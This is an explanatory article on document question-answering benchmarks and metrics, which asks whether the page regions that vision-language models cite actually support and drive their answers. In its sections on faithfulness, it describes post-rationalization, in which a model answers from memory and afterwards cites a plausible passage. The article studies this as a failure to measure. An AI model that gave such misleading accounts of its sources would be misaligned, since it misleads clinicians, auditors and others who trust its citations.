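# Do the page regions cited by document question-answering models support their answers?

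## What a cited region is, and what makes it faithful

Document question answering means answering questions about a document from images of its pages. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) introduced the task with 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images from the archives of five industries. A typical question asks for the ZIP code on a letter or the date on a seal. Question writers had to copy each answer word for word from the page, and the answers average 2.17 words. More recent benchmarks use longer documents and more demanding questions. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files averaging 40.6 pages, and many of the answers combine facts from several places.

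Most current document question-answering systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. Some also mark the place on the page that is meant to support the answer. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti et al., 2026) uses the term "visual answer grounding" for the combined task of giving an answer and locating the part of the image that justifies it.

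### What the model writes

The coarsest visual citation is a page number, which leaves the reader to search the page. A bounding box narrows the search to a rectangle on the page, given by the coordinates of two opposite corners. In the VISA system of Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), the model receives a question and screenshots of one or more documents. It returns an answer, the identifier of the most relevant document and the top-left and bottom-right corners of a box, all written as text, one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Ordinary software then draws the rectangle. Because the model generates the coordinates the same way it generates the answer, it can get them wrong just as it can get a date wrong.

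CiteVQA prescribes a tag for each box, with coordinates that run from 0 to 1000 across and down the page whatever its real size. In that format, an answer about an invoice might look like this:

```
The invoice total is €4,180.00:
<bbox page="3" x1="100" y1="520" x2="900" y2="820" />
```

The box begins a tenth of the way across page 3 and a little over halfway down. It covers 80 percent of the page's width and 30 percent of its height.

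The sample answer in the CiteVQA prompt probably swaps x and y in its box coordinates. Its box for a table caption is 14 units wide and 306 tall, and the box for the table is another tall, narrow strip beside it. If the axes are exchanged, the caption becomes a flat line directly above a wide table. A model that imitated the sample closely would draw its boxes in the wrong place.

Ma and colleagues also require each cited box in CiteVQA to enclose one element, meaning a complete unit of page layout such as a paragraph, table or figure. A box cannot be a single table row, part of a paragraph or a whole page, and a table's caption counts as a separate element. They chose whole elements because a layout parser, a program that divides a page into such units, draws nearly the same boundaries every time, while people who draw boxes by hand differ over how much to include.

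A model can also cite its evidence by quoting it verbatim, leaving other software to find the quoted passage on the page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) take this approach in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*.

When an answer takes several steps, the citation may be an evidence chain, a written sequence of pages, regions and reasoning steps that leads to the answer. *Look as You Think* (2025) prompts the model to give a box and an image number for every figure, table or fact it uses while reasoning. *DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal structure, a graph. The model first picks the relevant pages from low-resolution images, and a parser splits those pages into elements and records the type, box and content of each. The model then writes the graph and derives the answer from it. Each node is either one of the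 parsed elements or an intermediate result, and arrows show which nodes depend on which. For an invoice without a printed total, the graph might have one node for the subtotal, one for the tax and a third for their sum.

### Scoring the region and the answer

To score a cited box, a benchmark needs a gold region, the region that its annotation names as the evidence for the answer. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

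$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The result is 0 for boxes that do not touch and 1 for identical ones. VISA and CiteVQA both accept a box at an IoU of 0.5 or more, which is fairly tolerant for boxes of the right size. If the model draws a box of exactly the right dimensions but shifts it sideways by a third of its width, the boxes share two thirds of one box's area and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is 0.5 and the citation passes.

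It is much less tolerant of a difference in scale. If the gold region is a table with ten rows of equal height, a box around one row covers a tenth of the table, so the IoU is about 0.1. The citation fails even if that row contains the answer and most readers would find it more useful than the whole table. Boxes that are too large also fail. When Liu and colleagues used a parser to cut CiteVQA pages into blocks, 13.9 percent of the gold elements had no block with an IoU of at least 0.5, yet 95.6 percent of those unmatched elements lay wholly inside a block.

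One remedy is to divide the shared area by the area of the smaller box, as Ma and colleagues do when they sort CiteVQA failures by cause. The single row then scores 1, but so does a box around the entire page, so this measure cannot replace IoU as a test of precision.

For short answers the common score is average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), from *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019). The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string, as *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) specifies, gives a normalized distance NL between 0 and 1. The score for an answer *a* against a reference answer *r* is then

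$$s(a,r)=\begin{cases}1-NL(a,r) & \text{if } NL(a,r)<0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and ANLS is the average score over all questions. The metric was designed to give partial credit despite small errors in text recognition. For example, "App1e" for "apple" is one substitution in five characters and scores 0.8. Answers that are at least half wrong get no credit, on the assumption that the system picked the wrong text. *DocIntent* (2026) still uses the metric with the same cutoff.

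ANLS compares spelling, which is a poor guide to whether a number is right. If the reference is "€4,180.00", the answer "€9,180.00" is wrong by five thousand euros but scores 0.89, because only one character of nine differs. The correct answer "4180" needs five insertions and scores 0, unless the annotators listed it as an alternative. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from DocVQA in *Where is this coming from?*. The reference is "up to 12 milligrams", and "up to 1z milligrams" scores 0.95, while the correct answer "up to 12 mgs" scores only about 0.6. They also object that ANLS ignores whether the answer appears anywhere in the document.

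ANLS does not work on long answers. On CiteVQA, Liu and colleagues found ANLS scores between 0 and 8.7 out of 100 for answers that averaged 37 to 92 when a language model judged them. CiteVQA therefore uses a language model to compare each answer with the reference and grade it from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct.

### Four questions about one invoice

Suppose an invoice has three pages. A summary line on page 1 gives the total, €4,180.00. Page 2 lists deliveries and ends with a note that the total is on page 3. Page 3 has a ten-row table whose last row repeats the total. An annotator has marked the whole table as the gold region. When asked for the invoice total, a model answers €4,180.00 and cites a region.

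The answer here is correct, but three questions remain about the citation. Does the cited region match the gold region? Does it support the answer, meaning that a reader could establish the answer from it? Did the model's answer depend on it? The table lists five ways the model might have arrived at the same correct figure.

| Region cited | Where the model got the figure | Matches gold region? | Supports the answer? | Did the answer depend on it? |
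|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table on page 3 | That table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table on page 3 | Summary line on page 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Summary line on page 1 | That line | No | Yes | Yes |
| First six rows of the table | Summary line on page 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Note at the end of page 2 | Table on page 3, which it found through the note | No | No | Yes |

The citation of the summary line fails only because the annotator recorded just one of the two places that state the total. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, call the unrecorded place a copy. The box around six of the ten rows passes the usual threshold because its IoU with the table is 0.6, but it doesn't contain the total. The note on page 2 contains no amount, but it may still have been essential if the model would have answered with a subtotal without it.

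Right answers with unsupportive citations also occur in practice. One CiteVQA question is about the hourly rates of a technical lead and a programmer in the optional extension years of a contract. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave every rate correctly, starting at 170 dollars for the technical lead, but cited a different pricing table, in which the first-year rate is 145 dollars. The judge gave the answer 5 out of 5 and the evidence 1. The evidence grade comes from a model that judges whether crops of the cited regions support the answer, so a supporting region that is missing from the annotation, such as the invoice's summary line, can still get credit.

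A judge of this kind cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table, because the model's output is identical in both. Comparing the cited region with the gold region does not distinguish them either, even when the benchmark's makers chose the gold region by testing whether a model depended on it. Ma and colleagues covered candidate elements one at a time and kept those that a strong model could not answer without. De Grandis and colleagues chose the element whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in the reference answer. Both procedures show what the annotating model needed, but the model under test may have found the answer somewhere else.

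### Correct and faithful citations

The distinction between support and dependence comes from work on text. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation also requires that the model received the document and that the document had a causal effect on the statement.

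Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and has two documents. The first states that the capital is Berlin, and the second praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may instead produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then look for a document that supports it and cite the first one. That citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this process post-rationalization. Sometimes it leads the model to cite a document that doesn't support the answer, such as the one about nightlife, because it contains the word "Berlin".

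The definition also applies to pages if "document" is replaced with "region", but it requires the cited region to both support the answer and affect it. That leaves no term for a case like the invoice's note on page 2, which affected the answer without supporting it. It is clearer to call a citation faithful whenever the answer depended on the cited region, and to treat support as a separate property.

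The real source of a VLM's post-rationalized answer can be its training or another part of the same document. Training is quite likely to be the source if the question asks for a famous company's revenue, but unlikely if it asks for the total of a private invoice. Ma and colleagues tried to exclude answers that came from training by discarding questions that a large model could answer without the document, but they acknowledge that some of their public PDFs may have been in the training data of the models they tested.

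The order in which a model writes its answer and its citations is limited evidence of whether the cited region influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues regard citations as unfaithful by design when a system finishes the answer and then runs a separate search for sources. In the CiteVQA format, the box follows the sentence it is meant to support, so the coordinates cannot have influenced that sentence. The region itself could still have influenced it, since the model had the page in its input. When a chain places boxes before the final answer, they can influence it, but whether they do has to be tested. Wallat and colleagues' experiment on text citations found signs of post-rationalization even in a model trained to cite its sources.

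How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader does with the citation. An auditor who opens page 3 of the invoice and reads the total there needs only support, because the figure is on the page however the model got it. A box makes that check quick and helps companies keep a record of where each piece of data came from, a duty that Nourbakhsh and colleagues stress. Lawyers and clinicians often face a harder check, because their documents are long and technical and it can take an expert to decide whether a paragraph supports a claim. They may therefore have to trust some citations without a full review. A clinician who receives a recommended dose with a box around a guideline paragraph has reason to care whether the model took the dose from that paragraph. If the dose came from training and the model found the paragraph afterwards, it could attach an equally convincing paragraph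 to a wrong dose for the next patient.

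## Benchmarks that score answers and regions separately

The simplest way to study citations is to score answers and boxes separately and report an average for each. Most benchmarks with region labels work this way. For instance, *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) reports that BBox-DocVQA uses a language model to grade the answers and IoU to grade the boxes. In every study of this kind described below, general-purpose models answer questions far better than they locate the supporting regions. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the models, because box scores also depend on how the benchmark's makers drew the gold regions and which coordinate format they requested.

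### Short answers and word-sized boxes

BoundingDocs has 249,016 questions about 48,151 invoices, contracts, forms and other business documents in eight languages. Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues (2025) assembled it from existing datasets, most of which had no usable answer positions. To locate the answers, they ran the pages through optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters with coordinates. They then searched the output for each known answer and used the boxes around the matching words as the gold region. This works only if the answer appears on the page word for word, so they removed questions that call for reasoning or synthesis.

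In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025) tested the open models SmolVLM (2.2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7 billion), along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on version 2.0 of this dataset. The "zero-shot" prompt contains the page image and the question and asks for an answer and a box. The "anchors" prompt adds the words on the page with their coordinates. A third prompt, which Chen and colleagues call chain-of-thought, adds example questions with their answers and boxes. The last four rows of the table show methods that add a box after the model has answered.

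| Model | Prompt or method | ANLS | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | Zero-shot | 0.527 | 0.011 |
| SmolVLM | Anchors | 0.543 | 0.026 |
| SmolVLM | Chain-of-thought | 0.561 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zero-shot | 0.691 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Anchors | 0.694 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chain-of-thought | 0.720 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zero-shot | 0.737 | 0.031 |
| SmolVLM | DocExplainerV0 | 0.572 | 0.175 |
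| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DocExplainerV0 | 0.689 | 0.188 |
| SmolVLM | Text search | 0.556 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text search | 0.690 | 0.494 |

Higher answer scores did not come with more accurate boxes. The worked examples raised Qwen's answer score (ANLS) but lowered its box overlap score (IoU). Claude gave the best answers but drew less accurate boxes than Qwen.

Word-sized gold regions make IoU a very strict measure, so a mean of 0.05 doesn't necessarily mean complete failure. Suppose a date on an invoice is 100 units wide and 15 tall, on a page of 1000 by 1000. A box of exactly the right size has an IoU of 0.30 if it sits 8 units too low, and 0 if it sits 15 units too low. A box around the whole paragraph that contains the date, 800 units by 100, gets 0.02, although CiteVQA would require that box. The sample pages in Chen and colleagues' paper show boxes far from the answers, so some of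 the failure is real misplacement, but the mean IoU isn't enough to tell how much.

A mismatch in coordinate formats could also explain Qwen's low IoU. Chen and colleagues' prompt specifies the top-left corner followed by width and height, on a scale from 0 to 1000. When De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to draw boxes, they used absolute coordinates to match the model's original training. If Qwen answered Chen and colleagues' prompt in that format, the scoring code would have drawn a wrong rectangle from correct numbers. In a test on biological images, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found that reading one model's boxes in the wrong format would have lowered its mean IoU by 0.68. Results from the anchors prompt are some evidence against this explanation, though. That prompt includes word positions in the requested format, which Qwen could have copied,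 but its IoU was still only 0.051.

### Boxes added after the answer

The VLM produces the answer, and DocExplainerV0, the module in the table, predicts the box separately. An existing image-and-text encoder, SigLIP2, turns the page and the text into vectors. A small network combines them and outputs the box as the coordinates of two of its corners. Chen and colleagues trained only this network, so the module also works with proprietary VLMs that outsiders cannot retrain. It raised Qwen's mean IoU from 0.048 to 0.188 and SmolVLM's from 0.011 to 0.175.

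A plain text search did much better. It looks for the VLM's answer in the OCR output and returns the box of the matching words. However, Giovannini and colleagues had made the gold boxes by searching the same OCR output for the reference answer, so when the VLM's answer is correct, the search nearly always returns a gold box. Chen and colleagues point out that the search would fail on questions whose answer is not written on the page, which they hope a trained module will eventually handle.

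Neither method can show where the VLM found its answer. If Claude reads an invoice total from the page and SmolVLM guesses the same figure, both get the same box. That box may well support the answer, but it is unfaithful by design in Wallat and colleagues' sense. Likewise, a badly placed box from DocExplainerV0 is not evidence that the VLM used the wrong part of the page.

The module's network also always outputs the four numbers that define a box, so even an invented answer gets one. A text search can find no match, which would be a useful warning, but Chen and colleagues' version then searches for the first word of the answer instead.

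### Right page, wrong place

*ExStrucTiny* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) tests models on requests for several related values at once, such as the name and role of everyone who signed a form. It has 304 requests about 110 forms, financial reports, slide decks and web pages. Annotators wrote 102 of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the rest, and human validators then made an average of 25.5 corrections to each. For every value, the model must return the text, a page number and a box. Models may choose their own field names, so a language model matches these to the reference fields before scoring. An unmatched reference field scores zero on every measure.

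Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of twelve models, with an ANLS of 79.5, a page accuracy of 84.3 percent and a mean IoU of 14.4 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the open model with the highest ANLS, scored 61.4, 59.6 percent and 10.3 percent on the same measures. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between answer and region scores is now more informative than the scores themselves.

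Gemini's page score understates how well it identified pages, because missing fields count as zero. Gemini returned 88.1 percent of the requested fields. If both averages weight the fields alike, dividing by that share gives the right page for about 96 percent of the fields it returned, but a mean IoU of only about 16 percent. Gemini therefore seldom got the page wrong, and most of its localization errors were in the position within the page.

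Output format matters for region scores here too. Kimi-VL and Pixtral-12B had nearly the same answer scores, with ANLS of 41.0 and 42.3, but only 5.1 percent of Kimi-VL's fields followed the required output format, compared with 94.4 percent of Pixtral's. Kimi-VL scored 2.4 and Pixtral 38.4 on a measure of how close their boxes came to the gold regions.

### Location as part of the answer score

That measure, box proximity, comes from Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who use it to build location into the answer score itself. Their score, SMuDGE, needs no box from the model. It uses OCR output to find the words on the page that best match the model's answer, does the same for the reference answer, and measures the distance between the centres of the two places. On a page of width *W* and height *H*, the distance and the grounding score are

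$$d=\frac{|x_a-x_r|}{W}+\frac{|y_a-y_r|}{H},\qquad g=e^{-d/(1-d)}$$

where *a* marks the model's answer and *r* the reference. If nothing on the page resembles the answer, *d* is set to 1 and *g* is 0. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts box edges where it should add them, and so compares the sizes of the boxes. The version here follows the paper's description and the examples in its appendix.)

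A second component, *m*, compares the answers themselves. Text gets partial credit for similar spelling, but a number must match exactly, apart from differences of scale such as thousands or millions. The final score is

$$s=\alpha m+(1-\alpha)g$$

Nourbakhsh and colleagues mostly set α to 0.25, which gives location three quarters of the weight. They chose that value using the DUDE dataset, where high scores at that setting coincided with low calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

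The new score corrects the order of the two answers about iron in infant formula. "Up to 12 mgs" rises from 0.58 to 0.93, and "up to 1z milligrams" falls from 0.95 to 0.75. But 0.75 is still generous for an answer with no usable number, and it comes entirely from the answer's location. The grounding score also falls little with distance. An answer taken from one table row too low, about 2 percent of the page height, gets 0.98. At a fifth of the page height, the formula still gives 0.78, although the paper lists 0.02 for an example at that distance.

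Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescored the top ten entries on the DocVQA leaderboard as of September 2024. Only the human baseline and Qwen2-VL kept their places. On numeric answers, the human baseline fell behind two models, partly because people had rewritten "(16.1%)" as "-16.1%" and "1,700" as "about 1,700". The new ranking still correlated strongly with the old one, so most moves were small.

They also collected pairs of answers that ANLS and SMuDGE ranked in opposite orders and asked three researchers which answer deserved the higher score. On all three benchmarks in this test, the researchers usually chose the answer that SMuDGE scored higher. SMuDGE is probably the better answer metric, especially for numbers. As a test of citations, it has the same weakness as the text search, because it finds a place where the answer is written, which may not be the place the model would cite or the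 place it used.

### Scans, OCR and disputed boundaries

Gold regions made from OCR are affected by its mistakes. If the software misreads a figure on a poor scan, a search for the correct figure finds nothing and the question gets no gold region at that spot, so datasets built this way tend to lose the values that are hardest to read. Line breaks also cause problems when, as in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' method, the word boxes of an answer are merged into one rectangle. An answer that runs from the end of one line to the start of the next then gets a box around both full lines.

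Text matching can also mark regions unrelated to the question. In about 20 percent of cases in BoundingDocs, the answer's text appears more than once on the page, and Giovannini and colleagues accept every occurrence. They checked 172 such questions by hand and found that 38 percent had at least one unrelated match, which suggests that about 7 percent of all the annotations have this fault. It was more common among numeric answers, where 17 of 32 had at least one unrelated match because the same digits also appeared as page numbers, reference codes or other quantities.

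Boxes made by a layout detector have their own errors. In one task of *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a third of the reference boxes are shorter than 2 percent of the page height, so a prediction that is off by less than one line can miss the usual IoU threshold. Scoring the same predictions by the words they cover widened the range of model scores from 0–35 to 0–61.

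Human annotators also disagree about region boundaries. For *ViDoRe V3*, Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) had people draw boxes around the relevant content for 3,099 questions about a collection of 26,000 pages. When two or three annotators marked the same page for the same question, their areas had a mean IoU of 0.50 and an F1 (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) of 0.60. They usually agreed on the content but not on how much of its surroundings to include.

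The models scored far below even that level of agreement. Qwen3-VL-30B had an F1 of 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.065, with each prediction compared to the annotator it matched best. On pages where the annotators agreed closely, the scores rose to 0.311 and 0.208, so disputed boundaries explain only part of the shortfall. Some of Gemini's boxes would have been correct on the next or previous page, which looks more like a page-counting error than a failure to find the evidence. Gemini also tended to mark single cells or lines, while the annotators marked larger areas.

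In a separate test on ViDoRe's public questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.6 percent correctly when given images of the relevant pages. But at least one of six models had answered 48.6 percent of those questions correctly without seeing any document. Gemini 3 Pro may therefore not have needed any region of the page for many of its correct answers.

### Gold regions chosen by masking

DocAttriBench identifies evidence by testing which part of the page a model needs, rather than by matching text. De Grandis and colleagues took questions from eight existing datasets and kept those with a single page and at most one evidence box. A layout parser divided each page into elements, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rewrote the short reference answers into fuller ones, closer to what such models normally produce. The labelling method, MAPPET, masks one element at a time and measures how much less probable the reference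 answer becomes.

The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text probable. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to token number *k* of the answer when it has the page image *I* and the tokens before that one. For an answer of *N* tokens, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$\rho_I=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

If $I_Q$ is the same page with element *Q* masked, the attribution score of the element is

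$$\Delta_Q=\log\rho_{I_Q}-\log\rho_I$$

For example, a model might write an invoice total as two tokens, "4,180" and ".00", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 when the whole page is visible. Masking the price table lowers the first probability to 0.1 and leaves the second at 0.9. The perplexity rises from 1.18 to 3.33, so the table's score is ln 3.33 − ln 1.18, or about 1.04. Masking the payment terms lowers the first probability only to 0.76, for a score of 0.03. MAPPET therefore labels the table as the gold region.

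MAPPET then discards a question if the best element scores below 0.1 or leads the second-best by less than 0.1. This is meant to remove questions whose answer is not on the page, depends on several regions or appears more than once. Masking one copy of a repeated answer changes little if the model can read another. Where a source dataset already had a gold region, MAPPET keeps the question if that region scores above 0.1.

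A score of 0.1 is a low threshold, because it means the average token has become only about 10 percent less probable. But the score is an average, so long answers dilute it. If only one token depends on the table and its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the score is 0.21 for a 10-token answer and 0.08 for a 25-token answer, which fails the filter. MAPPET may therefore reject clear evidence because the answer is wordy.

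The finished dataset has 295,554 questions, 10,535 of them for testing. For the first of two checks on the labels, De Grandis and colleagues had three annotators mark the evidence for 100 questions from each source, keeping every valid box. On DocVQA, 98.9 percent of the labels that survived the filters matched a human box. When a label also counted as wrong if the source dataset's answer was wrong, the figure fell to 88.0 percent on DocVQA and was 74.6 percent on LongDocURL, a set of questions about longer documents. Even a perfect model would therefore lose points on some questions.

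The second check masked the gold regions of 1,600 questions and measured the change in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For InternVL2.5-8B, which was not used to make the labels, masking these regions lowered the average by 0.714, which roughly halves the probability of a typical token. A random mask of the same size lowered it by 0.178, while showing only the gold region raised it by 0.107. So on average, the regions contain what a model needs for the answer, and InternVL2.5-8B relies on them too.

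### What the models scored

De Grandis and colleagues tested fifteen general-purpose models from the Qwen and InternVL families, as well as VISA, a system trained to cite. They also trained three of the general-purpose models on DocAttriBench, using a method that adds a small set of new weights. A box counts as correct at an IoU above 0.5, and box F1 penalizes both missing and extra boxes. The table gives unweighted averages over the seven test sets, in percent.

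| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.2 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, fine-tuned | 56.1 | 63.9 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 61.5 | 59.4 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 58.5 | 65.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| VISA-7B | 54.5 | 47.7 | 23.7 |

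Qwen3-VL-32B was by far the best general model at drawing boxes. InternVL2.5-8B had an answer accuracy of 59.0 percent on DocVQA but a box F1 of zero. When Qwen3-VL-32B was given the reference answer and only had to locate it, its box F1 rose from 40.4 to 46.8, so not knowing the answer was a minor cause of its inaccurate boxes.

Fine-tuning raised box F1 by about 50 points or more and changed answer accuracy by no more than about three points. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. Before fine-tuning, a model may mark only the right line of a paragraph and be scored as wrong, but after thousands of examples it will mark the whole paragraph. The gain also appeared on test sets whose sources were not in the training data. On LongDocURL, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B's box F1 rose from 19.8 to 69.4. The gain was smaller on screenshots of web pages, where the same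 model went from 16.8 to 36.8.

All these results are for questions with one page and one region each. De Grandis and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the dataset when evidence is spread over several places, as it often is in CiteVQA. A model that does well on DocAttriBench might still cite only half of the evidence for a sum or a comparison.

### What two averages leave open

The separate scores don't give the share of correct answers that come with a wrong box. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and draws 80 correct boxes. Both averages are 80 percent whether the 20 wrong boxes belong to the 20 wrong answers or to 20 of the correct ones. In the first case every correct answer has a correct box, while in the second 25 percent of the correct answers have a wrong box.

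In general, let *A* be the share of correct answers, *B* the share of correct boxes and *J* the share of questions on which both are correct. *J* can't exceed *A* or *B*. The share of questions with at least one of the two correct is *A* + *B* − *J*, and since this can't exceed 1, *J* is at least *A* + *B* − 1. So

$$\max(0,\,A+B-1)\le J\le\min(A,B)$$

The share of correct answers with a wrong box is *W* = (*A* − *J*)/*A*. Inserting the two limits for *J* gives

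$$\max\left(0,\frac{A-B}{A}\right)\le W\le\min\left(1,\frac{1-B}{A}\right)$$

For *A* = *B* = 0.8, this is the range from 0 to 25 percent.

Separate averages for answers and boxes allow firmer conclusions when the boxes are very poor. Qwen's zero-shot mean IoU on BoundingDocs was 0.048, so at most 9.6 percent of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, since a larger share would have made the mean higher. Its ANLS of 0.691 means that at least 69.1 percent of its answers earned some credit. At least 86 percent of the answers that earned credit therefore had a box with an IoU below 0.5. Such bounds are least informative for models that score fairly well on both answers and boxes, which are the models people are most likely to trust.

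*SciEGQA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between mean IoU and answer accuracy across 14 models. In that test, a separate model answered from the cropped boxes, so a bad box removed the evidence it needed. The correlation doesn't establish that boxes support answers when one model sees the whole page and produces both, because that model can get either one right without the other.

DocAttriBench also reports how often the answer and the box are both correct, so the bounds can be compared with a measured result. On DocVQA, Qwen3-VL-32B had an answer accuracy of 72.9 percent and a box F1 of 41.8. Both scores allow partial credit, so they are only approximately shares of questions. Treated as shares, they imply that between 43 and 80 percent of the model's correct answers had a wrong box. The joint score of 29.3 implies that about 60 percent did.

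If correct answers and correct boxes were statistically independent, the joint score would be 0.729 × 0.418, or 30.5 percent, close to the observed 29.3 percent. On each of the other six test sets, the joint score is also within about two points of the product. Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers were therefore hardly more likely than its wrong ones to come with a correct box. That would be odd if the model usually read its answers from the regions it cited, although finding the right table and misreading it would also weaken the link.

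## Audits that require answer and region to be right together

CiteVQA passes a response only if both the answer and its evidence are right. In May 2026, Ma and colleagues used it to test 20 models and found many correct answers with citations to the wrong place, a combination they call "attribution hallucination". The best model failed on almost a quarter of the questions, and the best open model on more than three quarters. These failures include wrong answers, so finding how often a correct answer came with bad evidence takes further calculation.

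### Machine-made questions and gold regions

Ma and colleagues started with more than 100 million PDFs, mostly from the public web archive Common Crawl. They sampled about 250,000, had language models sort them by subject and language, and selected 711 documents from seven domains, 451 in English and 260 in Chinese. Of the 1,897 questions, 987 come with a single document. For another 487, the model receives several documents but only one contains the evidence. The remaining 423 need evidence from more than one document.

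Models also wrote the questions. The parser MinerU2.5 divided each page into elements and recorded their text and boxes. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash then searched the elements for related facts and collected them in an "evidence package". Their instructions required each package to span at least two pages and include at least two types of element, such as a paragraph and a table. Next, a model chose a question template and filled it in from the package. Ma and colleagues had derived the templates, including 138 for finance, from existing question sets. One template requires the reader to calculate an adjusted profit figure by applying every adjustment in a reconciliation table.

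To check that a package was sufficient, another model had to answer the question from the package without seeing the rest of the document. The test was fairly easy because the model also received a written chain of reasoning linking the elements to the answer.

Ma and colleagues then masked the elements of the package one at a time to find which were crucial, meaning that a model could not answer without them. They discarded questions that had no crucial element. The final questions have an average of 2.57 evidence elements, about 1.57 of them crucial. Text makes up 70 percent of the crucial elements and tables 22 percent.

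This step treats repeated facts inconsistently. The three-page invoice states its total in both a table and a summary line. If the package contains both, the question is dropped, as in MAPPET. But if the package contains only the table, and the model sees only the package, the table counts as crucial and the summary line is not recorded as a second place that states the total.

Experts with PhD-level training graded a random sample of 200 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages were 2.97 for difficulty, 4.43 for the quality of the answer and 4.91 for the quality of the crucial evidence. At most 4.5 percent of the evidence grades can have been 3 or lower, because each such grade is at least 2 points below the maximum and the average shortfall was only 0.09. By the same calculation, up to 28.5 percent of the answer grades could have been that low. The experts judged whether the recorded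 evidence supported the answer, but their grades don't show whether another place in the document would have supported it equally well.

Liu and colleagues found more problems when they compared the 987 single-document questions with the linked PDFs. They could not obtain a valid PDF for 117 questions, and for 4 others the evidence pages were outside the file. For 131 more, the annotated text did not appear at the annotated location. They also removed 16 questions because the document differed from the annotated version, which left 719. Some of the 131 mismatches may come from files that changed after annotation. Such mismatches affect anyone who reruns the original audit, though they would not have affected the audit itself.

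To further check their labels, Ma and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 examples from their pipeline and another on 5,000 human-annotated examples from ViDoRe V3. Their localization F1 scores were close, at 81.3 and 82.7 on one test set and 78.8 and 81.0 on the other. But both models trained only on those of Gemini 3 Pro's worked solutions whose boxes agreed well enough with the labels. That filter would have removed many bad labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about how common they are.

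### The pass rule

The first of the two evidence measures is recall, the share of crucial elements that the model found:

$$\mathrm{Rec}=\frac{\text{crucial elements with a cited box at IoU}\ge 0.5}{\text{all crucial elements}}$$

The second is relevance, the judge's grade from 0 to 5 for how well crops of the cited regions support the response. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, grades the answer separately on the same scale. A response passes if

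$$\mathrm{Ans}\ge 4\ \text{ and }\ (\mathrm{Rel}\ge 4\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{Rec}\ge 0.6)$$

Strict attributed accuracy (SAA) is the percentage of questions the model passes. To meet the recall threshold, the model must find every crucial element when there are one or two, but it can miss one when there are three or four.

One question in CiteVQA is how much the energy gap of niobium dioxide widens between two structural states. The reference answer is 0.26 electronvolts. Gemini 2.5 Pro found gaps of 0.14 and 0.40, subtracted one from the other and received an answer grade of 5. Its recall of 0.5 was below the threshold, but the response passed because the judge gave the cited regions a relevance grade of 4. Qwen3-VL-8B worked from two incorrect values, answered 0.20 and failed, receiving a grade of 1 for both answer and relevance.

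A substantial share of the passing responses passed on relevance alone, without sufficiently matching the gold regions. GPT-5.4 had an average recall of 31.0 percent, so at most 51.7 percent of its responses can have reached a recall of 0.6. Its SAA was 59.0, so it passed at least 7 percent of all questions on relevance alone. Qwen3.5-397B had a recall of 5.4 percent and an SAA of 18.3, so at least half of its passes were on relevance alone. The true figures are probably higher, because most questions have only one or two crucial elements and therefore need a recall of 1 to reach 0.6.

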